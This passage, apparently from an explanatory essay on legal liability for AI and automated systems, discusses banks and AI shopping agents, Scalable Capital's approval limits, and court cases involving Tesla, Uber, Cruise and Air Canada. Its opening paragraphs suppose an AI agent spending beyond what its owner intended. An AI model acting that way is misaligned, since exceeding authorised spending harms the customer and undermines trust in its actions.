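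Banks and their lawyers disagree on which rule will apply. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned in January that banks might end up paying for agents' mistakes. CBA, a trade body for American retail banks, argues that the limits may not protect customers who hand over their card details. It compares this to lending a card to someone who then buys more than the owner intended. A JPMorgan executive quoted by Payments Dive said it was unclear who would have to correct such a purchase.

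Comparing an agent to a friend who borrows a card is reasonable but incomplete. The customer can ask a friend who overspends to pay the money back, but an agent owns nothing. It is also uncertain whether software counts as a person for this purpose. A bank's terms alone cannot settle the matter, because customers cannot sign away their rights under the federal payment rules. The clause probably helps the bank most where those rules do not protect the customer anyway.

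Better design could prevent many of these disputes. Hong notes that when the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to AI assistants in August, it required users to approve every trade and did not let the assistants make payments or withdraw money. These restrictions limited the harm from bad suggestions, even though the bank could not control what an assistant would suggest. But a customer who has approved 50 sensible trades may stop checking new ones, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

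### What is left of the plea

None of these companies escaped responsibility by showing that its system had made its own decision, but only Air Canada came close to arguing this. Tesla blamed the driver, Cruise could point to another car, and OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Courts have therefore hardly tested Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap.

The argument that someone else was in control has worked better, though mostly to reduce the compensation owed. It cut the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds, and in the Uber case prosecutors charged only the operator. It was least convincing where the company had caused the other person's lapse or could easily have foreseen it. Uber left one person alone with a monotonous task, and the jury in the Tesla case accepted that the company had given drivers too little reason to stay alert.

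Settlements make it hard to generalize from the court record. Companies have most reason to settle when they expect to lose or fear a precedent, so the cases that reach a verdict are not typical. Uber, Cruise and Character Technologies all settled with the people who sued or could have sued them. Tesla refused to settle and lost at trial, though an appeals court may still reduce or overturn the verdict. The decided cases also had unusual facts, such as a chief executive as famous as Musk and a chatbot that contradicted a page on the same website.

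In each case the company had also made a decision that was easier to judge than the software. Someone switched off the brakes, left out part of a report or let a test continue after an alarm. The case of the cyclist hit by a driverless taxi would be harder if the fleet's record were as good as Waymo's and the company had advertised honestly, tested carefully and reported everything immediately. With no driver or misconduct to blame, the court would have to decide whether there was a defect, and it would find very little help in these cases.
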